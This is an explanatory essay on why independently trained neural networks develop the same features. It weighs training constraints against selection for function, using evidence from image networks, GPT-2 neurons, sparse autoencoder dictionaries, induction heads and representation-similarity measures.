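# Why independently trained neural networks develop the same features: constraints of training or selection for function

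## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Its designers start with random values and use a training procedure to adjust them gradually until the program does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two networks that start from different random values end up with different numbers, yet researchers who look inside them often find the same features.

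The best-known case comes from networks trained on photographs. The first stage of such a network consists of small filters, each responding to a particular pattern in a patch of the image a few pixels wide. After training, the filters tend to respond either to an edge or stripe at some angle or to a blob of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that this result had become so routine that anyone who got different filters from natural images suspected badly chosen settings or a software bug. The same filters appeared with different image collections and different training goals, both in networks that learned to classify pictures and in networks that received no labels. Nobody puts these filters into the network by hand, since people specify how a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026,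 *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Why edges, then? One explanation is that they are useful. Edges mark the outlines of objects, a network that detects them can tell objects apart more accurately, and training favours whatever improves accuracy. The other explanation is that edge filters would appear whether or not they helped. Photographs have strong statistical regularities, a filter a few pixels wide can take only so many forms, and the training procedure changes some things more readily than others. Together these could produce edge filters in every network even if quite different filters would have served just as well. (Biologists have a similar dispute about recurring animal forms, which may reflect natural selection or the limits of what an embryo's development can build.)

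### How a network learns

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule.

A network's architecture is the plan for how its simple units, or neurons, are arranged in layers and connected. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations differ from one input to the next. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, and each filter is a set of weights.

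The task enters as a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the procedure works out how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

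Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the set of all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (the list of those slopes, one per weight) and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. People often call the learning rule the optimiser.

The starting weights $\theta^{(0)}$ are drawn at random, and the random seed is the number that sets those draws and usually the order of the training examples. Two networks that differ only in their seed share all four ingredients. If both develop edge filters, the cause lies in those shared ingredients, but the comparison doesn't show which of them are responsible.

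A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Sometimes a single neuron represents one feature, but often a neuron responds to more than one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore also look for features as directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of many neurons that together track one property.

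### Strong and weak universality

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and the same circuits, which are groups of linked features with the weights between them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong version of the claim from a weak one. In the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same set of features and circuits. In the weak version, networks share common principles but implement them with features and circuits that are partly arbitrary, so different networks learn different members of one family. Both versions concern particular features and circuits, whereas the Platonic representation hypothesis is the broader claim that the whole representations of large models are converging.

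Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects. Each network received two of the 120 possible reorderings and had to output the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. The networks solved this by turning each reordering into a matrix, multiplying the two matrices and reading off the answer. There is a short list of basic ways to turn reorderings into matrices so that the multiplication comes out right, and several of them would work for this task. One network that the researchers analyzed in detail used two, one of which records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Other networks used different ones. How many they used, and the order in which they learned them, also changed with the random seed and the training settings. This is good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, at least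 for small networks on an algebraic task.

Much of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work, depends on the answer. Chughtai and colleagues point out that if universality holds, researchers can dissect a small network and expect what they learn to apply to a large one, whereas if it fails they would do better to build automated methods for studying the large one directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likewise treats universality as determining what kind of research on circuits makes sense. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, typically do not know whether it exists in the next size up or in a copy trained from another seed. The cause of recurrence matters too. A feature that the task demands should appear in any new model that does the task well,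 while a feature produced by a particular optimiser or architecture may disappear when engineers switch to another. Recurrence is also evidence that a feature does something for the network only if useless features seldom recur, and a training procedure could produce the same useless feature every time.

### Selection for function and constraint of training

Selection for function means that a feature is present because it lowers the training loss. A constraint of training is anything in the data, architecture, initial weights or optimiser that makes a feature likely, or rules out alternatives, independently of how much the feature lowers the loss. A feature can also be a by-product, which has no use itself but arises because something else lowered the loss.

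Gradient descent moves weights only in directions that lower the loss, at least over a short step, so in a loose sense everything a network learns helped when it was learned. It is more useful to ask whether a network with a different feature in that place would have ended up with a higher loss. If it would, selection explains the feature. If many alternatives would have done equally well and training still arrives at the same one, something other than the loss must explain it.

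A very small network shows how such alternatives can exist. Suppose a linear network has one input $x$, one hidden neuron and one output, and must learn to multiply its input by 6. Its output is $w_2 w_1 x$, so any two weights whose product is 6 give a loss of zero, such as 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −1 and −6. The activation of the hidden neuron, $w_1 x$, can therefore differ between networks that all have zero loss.

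Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer linear networks. The output is $W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are now weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations from $h$ to $Qh$ but leaves the output exactly the same. This allows so much freedom that, for a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve it perfectly and whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

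If the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible, the two weights in the small network must both be $\sqrt{6}$ or both be $-\sqrt{6}$. In the general case, the hidden activations can still rotate or flip as a whole, but the training data fully determine how similar the activations for any two inputs are. An optimiser that favoured small weights would therefore give every network the same internal geometry, even though other geometries would achieve the same loss. So selection and constraint can act together, since the loss may determine the function a network computes and leave the training process to determine how the network computes it.

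The distinction between constraint and selection is not always this clear. Braun and colleagues also show that a network can withstand noise in its inputs, or do well on new data, without a task-specific arrangement, but that it needs one to withstand noise in its *weights*. If the weights vary randomly during training, such an arrangement lowers the loss, so what looked like a constraint is then a case of selection.

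### Four tests

Most of the evidence on the two explanations comes from four kinds of comparison. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) applied versions of three of them to the first-layer filters of image networks. It measured how strongly the filters together respond to each spatial frequency, from slow changes in brightness across a patch to fine pixel-by-pixel detail. Trained networks were most sensitive to the middle of the range, and their sensitivity profiles correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across seeds and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two architectures. The measure ignores the shape of individual filters, so it captures the frequencies that edge filters respond to but not the edges themselves.

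Comparing a trained network with an untrained one, or with the raw data, can show whether a feature came from training. The frequency profile of the trained filters had a correlation close to zero with that of the random starting filters. Nor do the trained filters simply copy the statistics of the images. Brightness and colour at two points ten pixels apart are correlated at above 0.5 in the raw pictures, and random filters barely change this, but trained filters reduce it to about 0.2. The comparison is less favourable for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual interpretability scores for these features are often similar whether the language model is trained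 or random. If a feature exists before training, the loss cannot explain why it appeared, though it may explain why it survived. A feature that appears only during training is compatible with both explanations.

A second approach is to keep the function and change the training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. The paper compares two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that skull exactly. Every hidden neuron also computes a value for each pixel, so each can be displayed as an image. The evolved network came close to having one reusable component for each aspect of the picture, while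 the trained one split such aspects into redundant pieces and tangled them with other aspects.

Networks with the same output can therefore have different internals. The comparison doesn't show which difference in training was responsible, because evolution also grew the network's wiring and produced many other pictures before the skull. Kumar and colleagues expect other methods, including evolutionary ones, to produce the same disorder when they aim at a single fixed target. Matching internals would also be ambiguous, since a feature that appears under both optimisers may be there because it is useful or because both optimisers worked on the same data.

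Another test keeps the training but changes the task, most drastically by giving every image a random label, so that the network can only memorise. Chowers and Weiss found nearly the same frequency profile with random labels as with true ones, at correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, even though edges that help to recognise a dog should be of no special help when "dog" is an arbitrary set of pictures. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked beyond the first layer. They extracted the main spatial patterns from which each layer's filters are built and found the same set, slightly distorted, when the labels were random. This is strong evidence against explaining the features by their usefulness for the particular categories. It is weaker evidence against explaining them by usefulness in general, because the network still has to tell the images apart to memorise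 their labels, and a feature that helps with that would help under any labelling. The task does sometimes matter. When Chowers and Weiss made up labels that depended on how much of one frequency component an image contained, the resulting profile did not resemble the random-label one at all.

The remaining test is to remove the feature and measure the loss. A rise in loss shows that the network now uses the feature, but not why the feature arose. It may not even show that the feature was needed, since the later layers have adapted to whatever the earlier ones supply. This adaptation can be very specific. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the first four or five layers of a trained network and retrained the rest from scratch on the same task, accuracy fell, even though the retrained layers received the same features as the original ones.

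Preventing a feature from forming is more informative than removing it after training. Chowers and Weiss froze the first-layer filters at their random starting values and trained everything above them. In deep networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the loss was about the same, so these networks did not need the usual filter profile to reach a low loss. This may not hold everywhere, since on the much larger ImageNet collection, Yosinski and colleagues got worse results from random lower layers than earlier work on small datasets had suggested.

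Research on language models lets us compare removing a feature with preventing it from forming. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, develops components that link words according to grammar, such as a verb to its subject. Earlier researchers had found that deleting these components hurt the model more than deleting others. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra explains why this doesn't establish that the trained model uses them for grammar. They might be vestigial, like a human tailbone, useful early in training and later so entangled with the rest of the model that removing them does damage anyway. Conversely, a feature the model needed only during training would look unimportant at the end. Across 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds, Saphra and her co-workers found no significant correlation between how pronounced the grammatical structure was and either the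 loss or the model's grasp of grammar. Within a single training run, however, the structure appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, together with a sharp drop in the loss, and a jump in grammatical ability followed. Suppressing the structure during training kept the model poor at grammar throughout, and promoting it made the jump come earlier, but neither intervention made the model better at filling in words in the long run.

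## Neurons, features and circuits that recur across networks

### Neurons in image networks

The frequency profiles and filter patterns described above each summarise a whole layer. It is harder to tell whether two networks share an individual feature, because we first have to decide which neurons to compare. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so neuron 12 in one network may detect the same feature as neuron 80 in another.

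In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a convolutional network on ImageNet from different random starting weights, then paired neurons across copies by how they behaved. The copies classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of held-out images correctly. For each layer, the researchers computed the correlation across those images between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in another, treating each filter in a convolutional layer as one neuron. An algorithm chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A looser version paired each neuron with its most correlated partner, even if that partner was already paired with another neuron.

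The best pairs were nearly perfect copies. In the first layer, they included detectors for diagonal edges at particular angles and for blobs of colour. But many neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Their share was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This threshold is generous, since at a correlation of 0.5 one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other.

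One-to-one matching can miss similarity, though. If one network uses six neurons to represent human faces and the other uses five, one neuron has no match even though both networks represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting one neuron fairly well took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They also grouped the neurons of both copies by correlation and found many-to-many matches, such as four neurons in one copy and three in the other that all responded to green objects.

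They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but represent them with different neurons. A subspace here is the set of all weighted sums of a group of neurons' activations. Two groups can cover the same subspace without having any neurons in common, just as any position on a map can be described by distances north and east or by distances north-east and south-east.

The evidence for this is good only in the early layers. A penalty heavy enough to ruin the prediction gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, and the fourth layer's error was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.42 at best. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the deeper layers really differed or their fitting procedure had failed.

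Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave the idea of a shared subspace an exact definition. Let $z_x$ be the list of neuron $x$'s activations over a set of inputs. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon\,|z_x| \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. In words, a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ must reproduce each neuron in $X$ to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, and vice versa. This is a sensible criterion because the next layer only ever receives weighted sums, so it could get the same information from either group. Wang and colleagues proved that there is always a single largest match, and they used the share of neurons inside it as their measure of similarity.

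Wang and colleagues applied this method to several image networks, each trained from five random starts. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input were more similar, which they attributed to the shared images and the small number of weights in each filter. Layers near the output were sometimes more similar too, because networks that are all accurate must have similar outputs. Even in those layers, they found hardly any matches between single neurons or small groups of neurons.

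I think much of the apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues comes from how strict the two tests are. Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds the largest match by starting with all the neurons and removing any that the other network can't reproduce. Each removed neuron may have been needed to reproduce others, so a few failures can lead to many more. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differed or whether subspace matching was a poor measure. In both studies, individual neurons in the middle layers mostly did not recur. Since Li and colleagues' four copies performed equally well, good performance evidently doesn't require one particular set of neurons there.

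Other researchers started from individual features that they understood and looked for them in further networks. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) proposed universality as one of three claims about neural networks, all presented as speculative. The features include curve detectors, which respond to a curved boundary at a particular orientation, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have repeatedly found both kinds in image networks. This is compatible with the low counts above, because a list of recurring features doesn't show what share of all features they make up. A layer with hundreds of neurons can contain a few curve detectors in every network while most of its other neurons differ.

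### Neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues directly measured the share of neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2, a language model that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. For both the small and medium versions, they compared five copies that differed only in their random seed. They reasoned that a new seed is the smallest change one can make, so the similarity between these copies would be a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that differ in more ways.

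They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if the individual neurons have nothing special in common. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also looked for each neuron's best match among random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, and subtracted that score:

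$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is right in principle.

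Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium GPT-2 qualified as universal, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. However, size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same width and depth as the small GPT-2.

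The universal neurons are mostly easy to interpret. Many respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter alone and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to tokens that follow a comma, a token's position in the text, negation, plurals, or a subject such as medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them raises the loss considerably.

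More than 1 to 5% of a language model's *features* may recur, even if only that share of its neurons does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which lowers the correlation between networks even when the features are the same. For example, every network might represent legal language, recipes and baseball, but a neuron in one might respond to legal language and recipes while the closest neuron in another responds to legal language and baseball. If the three subjects are equally rare and never occur together, the two neurons have a correlation of about 0.5, which is too low to count once the baseline is subtracted. If each neuron responds to three subjects and they share only one, the correlation drops to about a third. The count of recurring neurons would be zero in this example, even though all the features recur.

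There is some evidence that features share neurons in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons, which recur across independently trained models, are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single, fairly rare meaning. The activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which is what a mixture of many unrelated signals tends to produce. Counting universal neurons therefore measures how often networks give a feature its own neuron, and counting the features that share neurons requires another method.

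### Features found by sparse autoencoders

The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. In symbols, it turns a model's activations $h$ at some layer into a much longer list $z$, with only a few entries above zero, and then into an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one feature in the dictionary, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the model's activations. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. In the popular TopK design, it also sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. An older design instead penalizes the total size of $z$.

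Researchers can compare two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model by measuring the angles between their feature directions, because those directions lie in the same space. Different models have different activation spaces, so researchers have to check which features respond to the same tokens in the same text.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activations correlated with it most. They then used two scores to compare how the two sets of feature directions were arranged. The alignment score measures how well the two spaces line up after the best linear transformation, and the distance score measures whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Between middle layers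 of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, the alignment score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The distance score was only 0.195, though random pairings gave almost zero. Small groups of features with related meanings often aligned well too. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

These scores cover only a selected part of the dictionaries, typically about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, kept only those that shared at least one of their top five tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. The scores therefore show that features which respond to similar words in two models are also arranged similarly in both, but not that most features have a counterpart, which Lan and colleagues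 don't claim.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. Both were trained on the same layer of the same language model, Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' reading directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) and their writing directions did too. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

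Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored high on an automated test, but the nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Since the language model was the same every time, this disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Even if two language models had exactly the same features in exactly the same directions, their autoencoders would agree on only about 42% of them by this test. A low match between two models is therefore hard to interpret without the score for two autoencoders trained on one model. The finding is compatible with that of Lan and colleagues, because a minority of features can match well across models even if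 most don't match between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

### Why the dictionaries disagree

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated where the disagreement comes from by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimating, for each feature, the chance that another run would contain a similar one. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to details of spelling or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings. Removing stable features from the rebuilt activations damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

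As a group, the unstable features still occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, although the individual directions within it changed. As in the map example, each autoencoder used different axes for the same area. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, even though the data contained the same 20 in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues note that some unstable features in real models may have another cause.

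The share of stable features also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table compares types trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same dictionary size. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
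|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type also captures the least of what is in the activations, so we shouldn't trust it just because it is stable. With more training, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

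A single setting can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M with three seeds for each value of $k$. They counted a feature as stable if both of the other seeds produced a close match. The share of stable features was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. The drop at 256 was partly because most of the dictionary had practically stopped responding to anything, but even among the features still in use, only about 16% were stable.

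Lim and colleagues also found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would be forced to find isolated directions, whereas a crowded region would leave room for different choices. The matched features also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the second-best matches did not. This is evidence that the matches don't arise merely because a crowded region makes it easy to find some direction within 45 degrees. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent. A rule for predicting stable features that they fitted on Pythia-70M also worked reasonably well on GPT-2 once they had rescaled its inputs, so what makes a feature recur seems to be partly the same in different models.

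Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder alone could produce the recurring features by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although automated scoring still rated many of the features as interpretable. This is good evidence that the stable features reflect something the language model learned. It also makes stability a better guide to what a model has learned than interpretability scores, which, as the previous section mentioned, often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones.

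The unstable features are harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but that we shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether two networks share a particular feature, only about whether they share the subspace it belongs to. If instead there is one correct list and current autoencoders recover it imperfectly, the low counts underestimate how much recurs. The autoencoders did miss part of a correct list in the artificial data, so the second possibility can occur, but we can't infer from this which is true of GPT-2.

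### Circuits

The induction head is the standard example of a circuit that recurs across networks. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word.

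In its basic form, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked with "Mrs". The later head, called the induction head, attends to tokens whose mark matches the current word. When that word is "Mrs", it attends to "Okafor" and raises the probability of that name. The two heads form a circuit because neither would be enough alone.

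Gurnee and colleagues count induction heads among the components that researchers have found repeatedly in language models. They also mention successor heads, which map an item in an ordered sequence to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday. This evidence differs from a neuron count because researchers usually recognise an induction head by what it does on repeated text. Two heads can therefore both qualify even if they are in different layers and do different things on other text. The parts that supply information to such a circuit may also vary. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in fairly early layers of GPT-2, that respond to the previous token, and they take these as a sign that a model can get the same information in several ways.

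### How much recurs

Simple features close to the input, such as edges and colours in image networks and particular words or letters in language models, recur most reliably. Induction heads also recur reliably if we define them by what they do. About half of the dictionary features in the main GPT-2 experiment appeared in nearly every run, which shows that the dictionaries are reproducible for one model but does not yet show that other models have the same features.

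Other features recur only as families. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become increasingly common after about the middle layer of GPT-2. Near the final layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. The pattern was nearly the same in all five seeds and appeared in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, although most of the individual neurons had no close counterpart. The shared subspaces in the early layers of image networks are another example, as are the spatial patterns from which, according to Guth and Ménard, different networks build their filters. These findings fit weak universality much better than strong universality.

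Most individual neurons in middle layers do not recur across networks, and neither do the rarer dictionary features. The strength of a feature can also vary a lot between networks, which the matching studies do not measure because correlation does not depend on scale. In one of Li and colleagues' networks, a second-layer neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8. Similar neurons in two of the other networks averaged about 27, and in the remaining network no such neuron was among the eight most active.

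## Whether whole representations converge

Counting matched neurons or dictionary features can miss similarity that is spread over a whole layer. Researchers can instead compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network, which doesn't require matching neurons or features. If each of two networks has nearly the same activations for a dog and a wolf, but very different ones for a dog and a lorry, their representations share some structure, whichever neurons are active.

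### Comparing networks through pairs of inputs

Suppose we run $n$ inputs through a network and record the list of activations $f(x_i)$ that each one produces at some layer. To compare inputs $i$ and $j$, we multiply their two lists neuron by neuron and add up the results:

$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The values for all pairs form a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, known as a kernel. Shuffling the neurons or rotating the activations leaves the table unchanged. Networks of different widths give tables of the same size, so we can compare them directly. We can also compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

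Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike two such tables are. It first subtracts averages so that every row and column sums to zero, then treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

The bars mark the centred tables. A score of 1 means the centred tables are identical except for scale. Every pair of inputs contributes to the score, including unrelated pairs.

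Nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less of the table. For each input, we list the $k$ inputs closest to it in one network, do the same in the other network, and work out what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average over all inputs. Here is an invented example with five photographs and $k = 2$:

| Photograph | Two nearest in network A | Two nearest in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
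| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | lorry, car | 0 of 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, cat | lorry, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Lorry | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is 5 out of 10, or 0.5, which is exactly what we'd expect from chance. Each photograph has four possible neighbours, so two chosen at random would include, on average, one of any given pair. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score unrelated networks would get.

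### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks increasingly capture the world that produced them.

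Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. The world is a series of separate events, and each photograph or sentence corresponds to exactly one of them. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, and under some mild conditions, its kernel approaches

$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

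where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. Two things are similar, in other words, to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. Since photographs and sentences correspond to the same events, both kinds of network end up with the same kernel and agree on every distance. As a check on real data, the researchers computed this quantity for colours that appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The resulting layout of colours roughly matched the one they got from language models' representations of colour words, and both resembled human colour perception.

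The main evidence comes from nearest-neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours, and grouped the models by how many of 19 other visual tasks they could do well. The models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. But 60 of the 78 came from two architectures trained with related objectives on a wide range of real and artificial image collections, so the weaker models may have differed because they were trained on different images.

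The more surprising comparison, between vision and language models, used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair of models, the researchers computed the overlap between every layer of the vision model and every layer of the language model, and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, had higher overlap than the others, but their overlap fell after further training on image classification alone.

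The highest scores reached only about 0.16, so a typical input shared one or two of its ten neighbours. The chance level for a single pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a substantial difference. Part of the mismatch must come from the captions, since a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and overlap rose when the captions were longer.

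The choice of measure matters too. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend toward convergence, even among models of the same kind. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours, partly because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but the idealised argument predicts agreement on all distances, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the theory makes.

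A separate objection to the word "reality" is that similar patterns of activation don't establish what those patterns represent, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The measurements would look the same if models trained on large datasets simply developed similar useful structures.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the apparent convergence is due to network size. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, and greater width or depth alone can raise a similarity score even when the representations have nothing in common.

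The effect of width shows up in two networks of $d$ neurons each that output only independent random numbers. The true correlation between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other is zero, but the correlation measured over $n$ inputs will be off by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The $d^2$ squares, each about $1/n$, total about $d^2/n$. CKA then divides by a term for the networks' similarity to themselves, which is about $d$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. The chance score is therefore about $d/n$. For wider networks, $d/(n+d)$ is a closer approximation. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if they had 100 neurons each and about 0.5 if they had 1,024.

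Nearest-neighbour overlap has no such problem, because its chance level of $k/(n-1)$ doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

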